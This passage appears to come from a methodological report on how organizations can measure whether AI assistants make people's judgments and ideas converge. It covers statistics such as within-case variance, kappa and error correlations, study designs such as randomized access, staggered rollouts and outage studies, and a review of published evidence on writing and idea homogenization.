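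An effective number can also hide the shape of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 AI-written metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, yet the effective number was 6.2 because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, it was 1.9. The river accounted for 85% of those answers and various rare metaphors made up the rest, but a reader could take 1.9 to mean two equally common metaphors. The largest share should therefore be reported next to any effective number. In organizations, an assistant that supplies lists of options may similarly raise the number of ideas people mention while they all recommend the same one, so the coder should record the main idea separately from the others.

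Coders who merge distinct ideas cause a different problem. Suppose a model coder lumps the hospital's original ten approaches into five pairs, and later combines the two approaches with two proposals each and the two with one each. The entropy measure then falls from 5 to 3.2, a drop of 36%, rather than from 10 to 3.9, a drop of 61%. The drop is smaller because merging removes more variety from the original set, which had more to begin with. Merging can also make ideas appear to narrow when they haven't, if the coder merges the later proposals only because an assistant gave them similar wording.

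People can check whether the model has merged distinct ideas into one category by recoding a sample of the texts. Automatic clustering of embeddings can't replace this check because its results depend on the method. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on metaphors about twelve topics, one found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17 and the third 4 to 23. Analysts should also publish the share of texts that the coder could not classify. In the same study, that share rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under some prompts, which made the counts hard to compare.

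### Verdicts

When people score the same cases, the most direct measure of spread is the variance within each case. If k people give scores x with an average of m, it is:

within-case variance = Σ(x − m)² / (k − 1)

For each case, the analyst calculates the variance of the k people's scores, dividing by k − 1, and then averages the variances over cases. The result is half the average squared gap between two people's scores. Dividing by k instead, as in the identity for the group's squared error, would make small panels appear to agree more than large ones. The measure requires at least two scores per case, recorded before people discuss the case. It can't show whether people had the same reasons or were right.

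Variance can also fall because scores reach the top of the scale. Four reviewers who would have scored a proposal 4, 6, 8 and 10 might use an assistant that makes each of them three points more generous. On a ten-point scale they can only record 7, 9, 10 and 10. The variance drops from 6.7 to 2, even though they disagree as much as before. The signs of this ceiling effect are a higher average, many scores at or near the maximum, and a fall in spread that occurs mostly among the strongest cases. Asking reviewers to rank the proposals as well would reveal differences that the scores don't show.

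The intraclass correlation sets disagreement within cases against differences between them. Let W be the average within-case variance and B the variance between the cases themselves, which is the variance of the case averages minus W/k. Then:

intraclass correlation = B / (B + W)

| Situation | B | W | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Reviewers agree more about each case | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
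| Everyone uses only half the scale | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Someone screens out weak proposals first | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

Within-case variance falls in the second and third rows, but reviewers agree more about which proposals are better only in the second. If an assistant makes everyone reluctant to give extreme scores, the variance will fall but the intraclass correlation will stay the same. In the last row, the reviewers haven't changed, and the correlation falls because the remaining proposals are more alike. Comparing intraclass correlations between years with different kinds of cases is therefore unreliable. If the same people score every case, the analyst can also subtract each person's average score first, which removes differences in generosity and leaves differences in how people rank the cases.

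For verdicts such as fund or reject, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. It compares the share of cases on which two people agree, A, with the share on which they would agree by chance, C, given how often each of them says yes:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

If two reviewers agree on 90% of proposals and each funds half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If each funds only a tenth, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. Kappa can therefore change with the funding rate even when raw agreement stays the same, so the report should also give the raw agreement and the funding rate. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement but work for larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing ratings.

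### Errors

None of these statistics distinguishes people who agree because they are right from people who share a mistake. For that, the analyst subtracts the known answer from each judgment and correlates the errors of every pair of people. If e and f are two people's errors on the same case, and E and F are their average errors, then:

r = Σ(e − E)(f − F) / √(Σ(e − E)² × Σ(f − F)²)

The formula for the effective number of judgments uses the average of r over all pairs. Estimating r reliably for a pair requires many cases that both members of the pair have judged. With twenty cases, chance alone typically moves a single pair's correlation by more than 0.2 in either direction.

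The reference answers also have to be accurate. Judges with independent errors will look correlated if the reference has errors, because subtracting a wrong answer shifts everyone's error by the same amount. If each judge's errors have a variance of 100 and the reference's have a variance of 25, the measured correlation will be 25/125, or 0.2, when the true value is 0. If the reference is equally accurate before and after an assistant's arrival, this bias affects both periods alike, so a change in r is more trustworthy than its level.

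For right-or-wrong verdicts, *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) uses the Q-statistic. It requires only four counts for each pair of people: the cases both got right (a), both got wrong (d), only the first got right (b) and only the second got right (c).

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Q is 0 when the two people's errors are unrelated and positive when they tend to fail on the same cases. If each gets 70 of 100 cases right, with 60 that both get right and 20 that both get wrong, Q is 0.85. The ordinary correlation between their results is only 0.52, so Q is unsuitable for the formula for the effective number. Q also reaches 1 as soon as b or c is zero. Suppose a senior doctor gets right every case that a junior doctor gets right, plus 20 of the 30 that the junior gets wrong. Q would be 1, although the senior doctor could correct two thirds of the junior's errors. Q works best as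 a quick comparison between people of similar accuracy. It can't separate hard cases from a shared source of error, since both make people fail on the same cases.

When there are several ways to be wrong, as in a diagnosis, it also matters whether people choose the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how often two language models give the same wrong answer, out of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. They then correct this for chance, using how often the other models choose each question's wrong answers.

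Text similarity can be a poor substitute for a direct measure of shared errors. One study of 38 language models compared how similar their answers to open-ended prompts were with how often they made the same mistakes on ten separate sets of test questions. The average shared-error score was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar answers and 0.139 for the pairs with the least similar answers. People may differ from language models in this respect, but an organization that wants to know about shared errors should measure them directly.

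### Why tests must resample people

Twenty reviewers form 190 pairs, and each reviewer belongs to 19 of them, so one reviewer with an unusual style lowers 19 similarity scores at once. A standard test that treats the 190 scores as independent will therefore make the result look far more certain than it is.

Treating pairs as independent observations overstates precision more as the group grows, because the number of pairs rises faster than the number of people. In simulations in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023), where pairs that shared a member had errors correlated at one third, 95% intervals contained the true value only 42% of the time with 50 people and 29% with 200. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They report a modest difference in similarity between two sets of conference reviews with a t statistic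 of 3,218, where anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. A value that large results from counting roughly 1.9 billion pairs as separate observations when there were 75,800 reviews. The difference may well be real, but the test greatly overstates how precisely they measured it.

*Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* gives the remedy as "resample agents, never dyads", where a dyad is a pair. To get a margin of error for an average over pairs, the analyst draws as many people as the group has, at random and with replacement, and keeps all of each person's texts together. The analyst then forms every pair among the people drawn, recalculates the average, and repeats the process about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. Some people will be drawn more than once, and the analyst has to leave out pairs of a person with themselves, as Tieman and Markou do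 with their models, because these pairs would make the group look more alike than it is.

Counts of ideas and Vendi scores need a different procedure, because duplicated people lower them and there are no pairs to leave out. If the organization chose at random who got the assistant, the analyst can repeatedly shuffle the group labels among the people, recalculate the difference between the groups, and see how often it is at least as large as the real one. Six people in each group give 924 possible assignments, which is enough for a test. Shuffling also suits small panels in general. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) gives one formula that allows for pairs with a shared member, but *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) notes that such formulas tend to understate the uncertainty when there are few people.

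If twelve reviewers all score the same five proposals, resampling the reviewers shows how much the result might change with other reviewers, but not with other proposals. To generalize to other reviewers and other proposals, the analyst has to resample both.

### A minimum set of measures

An organization that can use only one measure should choose the within-case variance of the scores people give before discussion. This measures the spread of judgments directly and requires no language model or human coder. The organization should also report the average score and the intraclass correlation, which together show whether scores cluster near the top of the scale or people use only a narrow part of it. For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent measures are raw agreement, the approval rate and kappa.

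The second measure should be the effective number of ideas, calculated with the entropy formula and reported with the plain count of ideas and the share belonging to the most common one. Scores can stay just as far apart even when everyone has stopped raising a particular objection, and people can only detect that by reading the reasons. A few dozen texts coded by two people are more useful here than thousands coded by a model that nobody has checked.

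The third should be the average error and the error correlation on whatever cases have known answers. Even a small set of these cases is worth building, because without it an organization that finds narrowing cannot tell whether its people have become better informed or have started to make the same mistakes.

Embedding similarity ranks last among these measures. It takes little enough effort to run every month on everything people write, and a rise that remains after matching texts for case and length is a good reason to start coding the ideas in them. But neither a rise nor a flat line is enough by itself to show whether judgments have narrowed.

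## Designing a study that can detect convergence over time

To measure within-case variance, an organization needs several people's scores on the same case, but ordinary work seldom produces them. Claims handlers settle their own claims and managers appraise their own staff, because having five people do every job would cost five times as much. Kahneman explains in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that nobody can identify noise in a single judgment, only in a set of them.

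Suppose the variance of an insurer's settlements fell from 100 to 80 in the year it introduced an assistant. Each claim has one handler, so the variance combines differences between claims with differences between handlers. If claims originally contributed 60 and handlers 40, the handlers' part may have halved to 20. Or the claims may have become more alike, perhaps because there were fewer storms, while the handlers disagreed as much as before. The insurer's records fit both explanations equally well. If the insurer assigns claims at random, an analyst can compare the handlers' averages to see who is more generous, but can't tell how differently two handlers would have treated the same claim.

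In a few kinds of work, several people already judge the same case. Several reviewers score the same grant proposal, and several stock analysts forecast the same company's earnings, which the company later publishes. In other kinds of work, researchers have to create this overlap themselves.

### Shared-case panels

A shared-case panel is a set of cases that several people judge independently. An organization might take forty past cases, remove the names and outcomes, and ask the same staff to record a score and their reasons for each before they talk to anyone. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) calls this type of study a "noise audit". In its most detailed model, differences between judges accounted for 60% of the variation in ratings of research papers, and differences between the papers accounted for 8%. Separating these two sources of variation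 requires more than one judge per paper.

One audit measures the spread of judgments at one moment, so detecting a change takes at least two. If staff see the same cases twice, they may remember their earlier scores, but a new set of cases may be easier or harder. To avoid both problems, half of the staff can judge one set of cases before the organization introduces the assistant and a second set afterwards, while the other half judge the sets in the reverse order. Each set then appears in both periods, so any difference in difficulty cancels out.

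The organization also has to decide whether people may use the assistant during the panel. Allowing it lets the organization measure whether the range of judgments in assisted work has narrowed, while disallowing it shows whether people have come to think more alike even on their own, which could happen if an assistant's influence outlasts its use. Both are worth measuring, with the unassisted cases first so that the assistant's answers on one case don't influence people's judgments on the next.

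People who know they are taking part in a panel exercise may read more carefully than usual, or avoid the assistant because they feel examined. Mixing panel cases into the normal workload helps, if staff have agreed to it in advance. A panel only supplies comparable measurements, so to attribute a change to the assistant, the organization also needs a comparison with people or periods that didn't have it.

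### Random access

The strongest design uses a lottery to decide who gets the assistant. Both groups judge the same panel before the lottery and again some months later. For each round, the analyst divides the standard deviation of scores in the group given the assistant by that in the other group, then divides the second ratio by the first. A result of 0.8 means that access narrowed the spread of judgments by 20%. New guidelines, unusual cases and a change of manager affect both groups, so the analyst doesn't have to identify them all.

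The lottery assigns access, though, and people decide how much to use the tool. In a field experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports usage rates of 39.3% among the agents with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment and 18.3% among those with the highest. It therefore estimates the effect of having access separately from the effect of using the tool. For an average outcome, such as customer satisfaction, researchers can calculate the effect of use by dividing the effect of access by the difference in usage between the arms.

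That shortcut fails for spread. Suppose reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 2. Half of them take up the assistant, which cuts the spread among users by 20%, to 1.6, and makes users a point more generous. The standard deviation of the whole arm then falls by only 6%, because a gap has opened between users and non-users. If users become two points more generous, the arm's spread rises by 3%, even though the users now agree more with one another. Analysts should therefore look at users' and non-users' averages as well as the spread of the whole arm. (Comparing the spread of users with that of non-users doesn't solve the problem, because the people who choose to use an assistant may have been more alike to begin with.)

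Unofficial AI use is probably the most common problem in these studies. Reviewers without official access can open a chatbot on their phones, and if they do, the study compares two groups of AI users and underestimates the effect. An anonymous survey after each round gives a rough estimate of how many did. If the number is high, the study still measures what official access adds, which may be what management wants to know, but not how AI use affects judgment.

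Spillover between colleagues also makes the arms more alike. A reviewer without the assistant may adopt an objection the assistant often suggests after hearing it from a colleague. Randomly assigning whole offices reduces spillover, but the effective sample size is then closer to the number of offices than the number of reviewers. With four offices in each arm, one unusual office could produce the whole result.

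Researchers sometimes randomize the cases instead, so everyone gets advice on some cases and not others. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), for example, clinicians received advice on all but one randomly chosen case, which provided a sample of unaided decisions. Randomizing cases requires fewer people and cancels out fixed differences between them, but it assumes that advice on one case has no effect on the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the usual estimate from such trials becomes biased if people gradually defer more to the algorithm, start to ignore it, or learn when to trust it. Of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes.

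Some organizations can't deny anyone the assistant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in selective college admissions. The researchers built two predictive models from the same features but slightly different historical data, then used the differences between the predictions to test whether arbitrary modeling choices affect admissions readers' decisions. An organization could adapt the idea by giving one arm a single assistant and dividing the other arm among several. This would test the effect of sharing an assistant rather than of having one. Rival models often give similar answers, so a null result could just mean that the second arm wasn't very varied.

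### Staggered rollout

If everyone will eventually get the assistant, the organization can randomize when each person starts. In each period, the analyst compares people who have started with people who are still waiting. This assumes that the order is random, or at least unrelated to how people's judgments were already changing, and that nobody changes their behavior in anticipation. Many rollouts break the first assumption by starting with volunteers. Also, once the last group has started, no one is left to compare them with, just when long-term effects might begin to show.

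Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to deal with this. Some people always have the assistant, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some lose it at staggered dates. That gives four groups to compare at any given time, which the analyst can use to separate effects that a simple rollout mixes together. They define these effects for the average outcome of decisions, but the same comparisons work for spread. Suppose, for example, that the groups' standard deviations on a panel are as follows:

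| Group | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 2.0 |
| Using it for the first time | 1.8 |
| Have always had it | 1.5 |
| Always had it until now | 1.7 |

First use narrows the spread of judgments by 10%, which Wang and Baiocchi would call the immediate effect. Habituation narrows the remaining spread by 17%, for a total of 25%. In the last row, the judgments of people who have just lost the assistant are still 15% closer together than those of people who never had it, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from a change in how people think.

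Estimating a standard deviation requires several people in every group. With five periods, the full design has ten schedules, and Wang and Baiocchi illustrate it with twenty people, or two per schedule on average. Two people per schedule can be enough to estimate averages, but they are far too few to estimate spread. An organization that wants to study narrowing should use only two or three waves and put as many people as possible into each.

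Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which few vendors of chat assistants will promise. If the vendor updates the assistant between waves, those who start later receive a different treatment. The organization can ask the vendor to freeze the version. If that isn't possible, it can run the panel cases through the assistant every month without showing anyone the answers, and keep a log. The analyst could then see any sudden change in the assistant's answers and check whether people's judgments moved at the same time.

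### Withdrawals and outages

An organization that has already given everyone the assistant can test for convergence by taking it away temporarily. If shared use is narrowing judgments, their spread should widen when people work without it. This assumes that people return to their old habits quickly and that losing the tool has no other effects. They may rush, put off hard cases, or switch to another chatbot, and anyone who consulted the assistant an hour earlier still remembers its answer. A planned withdrawal on randomly chosen days, with panel cases ready, handles some of these problems. Unplanned outages are less convenient, but they affect many people at once, and their timing is usually unrelated to the cases.

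*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses ChatGPT outages to study small investors in the United States. It covers 21 full outages during stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024, which lasted between 16 and 390 minutes. For each outage, the study compares trading in every five-minute interval with trading in the same stock at the same time of day on the five preceding trading days, leaving out any window that overlapped another outage. The final sample has about 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks. OpenAI's incident reports gave causes for 11 of the outages, such as software bugs and power failures, and none of these causes had an obvious connection to the stock market.

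Retail investors (individuals trading for themselves) traded 5.6% fewer shares during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some of them rely on it. Three measures of disagreement rose at the same time, and He concludes that ChatGPT normally acts as a "belief homogenizer".

He had no access to anyone's opinions or to individual accounts, so he based all three measures on trading volume, reasoning that people trade more when they disagree about what a stock is worth. The first measure is the fraction of a company's shares that retail investors traded minus the turnover of the whole market. It can rise even when retail trading falls and nobody changes their mind. For example, if retail turnover drops from 10 to 9 and market turnover from 20 to 17, the measure rises from −10 to −8. The second measure is the first minus its usual level, so it has the same problem. The third compares retail turnover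 with the amount predicted from the size of price movements. It doesn't subtract market turnover, but prices were also calmer during outages, which lowers the prediction and can make ordinary trading look unusually high.

Other evidence from He is more direct but weaker. The largest common pattern in price movements within an industry explained 14.1% of the variation during outages, compared with 20.8% at other times. Stocks moved together less, as one would expect if ChatGPT had been coordinating investors, but prices reflect institutions' trading as well as retail investors'. For retail orders alone, the figures were 1.5% and 2.5%. The balance between retail buying and selling was no less one-sided during outages and fluctuated only slightly more. As a check, He tested false outages dated one day before the real ones and found no significant effects. However, the number of retail trades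 still fell by more than half as much as in the real outages, which suggests that the preceding days are an imperfect comparison.

Narrowing could also mean that investors had become better informed. He argues against this because prices normally fell briefly after heavy retail selling and then recovered within days, as if investors had overreacted, and this pattern weakened when ChatGPT was down. Most estimates of the weakening are only marginally significant. During outages, market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% and firm-specific volatility by 12.1%, which He attributes to investors' mistakes becoming less correlated.

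Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, had already studied outages and reached a more favorable view of ChatGPT. They too found that trading volume, short-run price impact (how far a trade moves the price) and the variance of returns fell during outages. They consider this consistent with a drop in informed trading, since prices move when people who know something act on it. He found similar falls and took them as signs that herding had eased. It is hard to say who is right without seeing what investors asked ChatGPT or what they did with the answers. Cheng and colleagues also found that AI-assisted trading makes stock prices more informative in the long run, which supports their view.

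Chong also reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that the eight outages studied reduced institutional trading more than retail trading. If the same happened in He's sample, turnover would have fallen more across the whole market than among retail investors, which could raise He's first two measures of disagreement even if retail investors' beliefs did not change.

The two accounts may also both be true, but at different levels of use. In *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, Cheng told Lee that the improvement came from a relatively small number of users, and that there would "only be one voice in the market" if nearly everyone traded on one tool's recommendations. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model of this pattern, in which efficiency first rises with adoption and then falls as correlated errors accumulate. Its outage data suggest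 that prices absorb information more slowly when ChatGPT is down.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT allowed a cleaner comparison. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same firms and kept their access. They also ran AI-text detection on the analysts' reports to confirm that the Italians used AI less. The ban made forecasts less accurate. An organization could copy this design and also measure the spread of judgments. A study by Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov, cited by He, used individual investors' accounts and found that the ban made holdings more correlated and portfolios more volatile. This is in some tension with He's conclusion, although correlated holdings are not the same as correlated opinions.

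### Interrupted time series

Many organizations give everyone the assistant on one day and only later wonder what it did. If they have comparable measurements from many earlier months, they can project the old trend forward and look for a break. With y as the measure of spread, t as the month and T as the month of launch:

y = a + b·t + c·after + d·after·(t − T)

Here "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on, so c is a sudden jump and d is a change in slope. The analyst has to assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed around the same time. If people adopt the assistant gradually, there may be no jump. Changes in the material can also look like a break, as happened with the Reddit comments whose length stopped shrinking about the time ChatGPT appeared. A department that got the assistant later, or never, is a useful comparison because most other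 causes of a break would show up there too.

Much of the evidence on writing, including Sourati and colleagues' study of more than 880,000 texts, uses time series. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used a time series of people's messages to chatbots. They suspected a feedback loop in which models learn from users, users absorb the models' views, and the next models learn from those users. If they were right, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start falling faster whenever a newly trained version replaces an old one.

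The researchers tested this on WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to extract concepts from the messages, then arranged the concepts in a tree that branches from general themes into specific concepts. Their main measure is higher when two randomly chosen concepts are far apart in the tree. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

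On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes in the data, but for the last GPT-3.5 version, several other measures showed no clear change. Over the whole year, variety in moral, political and religious concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to check that the results didn't come from different people joining. All six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

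Qiu, He and colleagues call this preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they think. The WildChat users also weren't judging the same cases, so this is evidence about the variety of topics more than about judgment. The researchers' choice of dates is worth copying. They used the dates when the website switched versions, which usually came after OpenAI's release dates, so an organization that relied on the vendor's announcements would usually look for the break too early.

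### Before-and-after comparisons

The weakest design compares one measurement from before the assistant was introduced with one from after. It cannot separate the assistant's effect from the effects of any changes in staff, cases, guidelines or workload. Using the same cases both times rules out differences in cases, but not the other explanations.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts of the same events before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The forecasts came from Metaculus, a website that combines people's probability estimates for future events into a community forecast. Spiro found 179 yes-or-no questions that were open throughout the period, and compared the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. He also had three language models forecast the same events and checked whether the community forecasts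 had moved toward the models' forecasts.

It had, slightly, with a correlation of 0.20. But a community that learns more about an event should move toward the truth, and the models' forecasts tend to lie in that direction as well. Spiro therefore estimated both influences together:

change in community forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (model forecast − earlier forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The pull toward the models, c, was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073, p = 0.36). This means that if the models were ten percentage points above the community, the community moved up by about a quarter of a point, which could easily be due to chance.

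The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a pull as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a modest influence. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give 80% power, but his reported standard error of 0.025 implies about 1,300. Timing is a larger problem, because the second forecast came only two months after ChatGPT's launch, before the three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) existed. Forecasters who consulted ChatGPT that winter may have received quite different answers.

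The study also did not measure whether individual forecasters' judgments moved closer together, which is the kind of narrowing that matters to an organization. The community forecast is a kind of median, so if every forecaster had moved halfway toward it, their spread would have halved but the median would have stayed the same. Spiro found no significant change in variance (p = 0.94), but this was the variance of the community forecast across different questions. The forecasters on each question could have converged without affecting it.

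Using 568 questions, Spiro also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models and concluded that they act almost as a single source. By the formula for the effective number of judgments, three such models would count as 1.2 independent ones. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figure can't be applied to current assistants. It also probably overstates how many mistakes the three models shared. Each error is a probability minus an outcome of 0 or 1, and all the models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half of the events happened, even two people who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have errors that correlate at 0.75. Comparing the models with human forecasters on the same questions would have made the figure easier to interpret.

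A panel built from an organization's past cases can also make its assistant look more accurate than it is in daily work. If the outcomes of those cases are public, they may be in the assistant's training data. In Spiro's data, all three models were both extremely confident and right on 27% of the questions, which he treats as a sign that the answers were in their training data.

### How many people and cases a study needs

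Spread is harder to estimate than many people expect. If n people make independent judgments and their scores follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of their standard deviation has a standard error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)). For the difference between two arms of n people each, this becomes 1/√(n − 1). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a proportional fall f in the standard deviation, each arm therefore needs:

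n = 1 + (2.8 / ln(1/(1 − f)))²

Detecting a 10% fall in the spread of judgments requires about 710 independent judgments per arm, a 20% fall about 160, and a 30% fall about 63. If 30% of the people in the comparison arm secretly use the same assistant, a true fall of 20% looks like 15%, and the study needs about 285 judgments per arm instead of 160. It also needs more judgments if the scores include more extreme values than a bell curve would.

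Few organizations can find 320 people to judge a single case, but an organization can ask fewer people to judge many cases. If eight people per arm each judge forty cases, each case gives seven independent pieces of information about spread in each arm. The number is seven rather than eight because the analyst estimates the case's average from the same scores. Forty cases give 280 pieces per arm, so 280 replaces n − 1 in the formula, and the study can detect a fall in spread of about 15%.

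That is true only if the judges' scores are otherwise independent, and they rarely are. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) restates how Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide up the noise between judges:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the part that comes from differences in overall generosity, and a generous judge is generous on all forty cases. If an arm happens to include two unusually harsh people, its spread will look large on every case, and adding more cases only repeats the accident. Let k be the number of judges per arm, c the number of cases, and s the share of within-case variance that comes from level noise. The number of independent pieces of information is then about:

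(k − 1) / (s² + (1 − s²)/c)

When s is 0, this equals c(k − 1), or 280 in the example. When s is one half, it is only 26, and adding more cases cannot raise it above 28. Both designs below collect 320 judgments per arm. The table gives the smallest fall in standard deviation that each can detect with 80% power.

| Share of variance from level noise | 8 judges, 40 cases | 32 judges, 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
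| None | 15% | 15% |
| One quarter | 27% | 18% |
| One half | 42% | 25% |

Using more judges with fewer cases each is therefore usually better, although ten cases may not represent an organization's work very well. A large pool of staff can cover more of that work if different groups judge different sets of ten.

An organization with only eight people per arm can recover much of the lost power by subtracting each judge's average score, which removes level noise. With forty cases, the study can then detect a fall of about 16%. But it no longer measures whether people have become equally generous, which is one way an assistant might narrow their judgments. Measuring the same judges before and after keeps that information and still removes much of the luck in who landed in which arm. Pattern noise causes a milder version of the problem. For example, a reviewer who distrusts surveys will mark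 down every proposal that relies on one, so forty varied cases are more informative than forty similar ones.

These calculations are most useful before the study starts, while the organization can still change the design. If it has sixteen reviewers and half of their disagreement comes from some scoring more generously than others, a single round of raw scores would probably miss a fall of 30%. The organization then couldn't conclude from a non-significant result that no narrowing had occurred.

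## Evidence from writing and idea generation

Very few researchers have asked a panel to judge the same cases with and without an AI assistant. Many more have compared essays, stories and product ideas, which are easy to collect by giving strangers the same prompt. Most of this evidence can therefore show whether people submit more similar work when they use an assistant. It can't show whether their judgments also become more similar, because people can submit similar work and still disagree about whose is best.

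### Style in 880,000 texts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts, mostly from a Reddit forum for short stories, the American local-news site Patch, and the abstracts of computer-science papers. For each month from January 2018, the researchers calculated the variance of a writing-complexity score. This variance should fall if writers are converging on one style, because very plain and very elaborate texts should both become rarer.

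Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance was already falling among the abstracts, roughly flat among the stories, and rising slightly among the news articles. Afterwards it fell in all three, and almost three times as fast as before in the abstracts. Only the news articles showed a sudden drop at the release.

The researchers also ran software that flags AI-written text and tested whether the share of text it flagged helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the stories but not for the news. The result for the stories is fragile because the model included twenty months of lags, so about 40 coefficients were estimated from only 63 months of data.

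A rewriting experiment gives clearer evidence about cause. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. In most combinations of model, instruction and text type, the variance fell by between about a fifth and a half (11% to 29% in standard deviation), but it rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

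Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that styles became more similar "without changing the overall meaning". That is a fair description of the rewriting experiment, in which a story about a man tied to a chair, for example, kept the same subject after it was polished. The researchers compared each text with its own rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores exceeded 0.95, although the embedding model they used tends to give fairly high scores even to unrelated texts.

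But this check doesn't compare different people's texts with one another, so it can't show whether their ideas became more similar. In the rewriting experiment they presumably didn't become much more similar, since each text kept its subject. The monthly data on stories, news and abstracts don't measure meaning, so they can't show whether people who now start from an AI draft write about more similar things. The similarity score can also stay high when a judgment changes, because dropping a single word, such as the "perhaps" in the student's essay on self-driving cars, hardly changes the embedding of a whole text.

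Sourati and colleagues then tested how much the rewritten texts still revealed about their authors. They trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, personality and party from people's original texts, then applied them to the rewritten ones. The average F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, dropped by about 0.06. The errors were also systematic, with Republican authors often classified as Democrats and younger authors as older. Some of the drop may have occurred because the classifiers were not trained on the rewritten style, rather than because rewriting removed information about the authors. Retraining the classifiers on rewritten texts would have separated these two explanations.

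The researchers also tested links between particular words and traits, and reported that rewriting erased many of them. Some of these links had barely weakened. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and they counted it as lost because it was no longer statistically significant. The link between gender and negative emotion words shrank much more, from a standardized difference of 0.25 to 0.09.

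The study ends with a warning that less varied language could narrow the range of thought. That is speculation, since the researchers didn't measure anyone's thinking, and people had written the original texts years before a model rewrote them. The opinion article that Sourati and two colleagues published in March 2026 goes further, predicting what he described to USC Dornsife as "standardized expressions and thoughts across users". The 880,000 texts support only the prediction about expressions.

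AI may even make people's wording more varied while making their ideas more alike. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues tested whether this happens in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, using the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants. If it happens in an organization, a monthly chart of vocabulary would show healthy variety while the reasons people gave were converging.

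An assistant has more opportunity to influence content when it helps write the first draft. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays with a model that suggested text. Different people's essays became more alike when the model had been trained to follow instructions. Padmakumar and He traced this mainly to the sentences the model contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before.

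### The early experiments on ideas

The best-known early experiment is Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Outside readers rated the stories more highly on average when the writer had access to AI ideas, and the less creative writers gained the most. But when Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others, the stories from the AI groups were more alike. (These are the stories that Liu and Shu later used to show how a popular correction can reverse a result.)

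Each writer had a good reason to take the AI's suggestion, since it tended to improve the story. But the stories became more alike, which was visible only across the full collection, and no single writer saw that.

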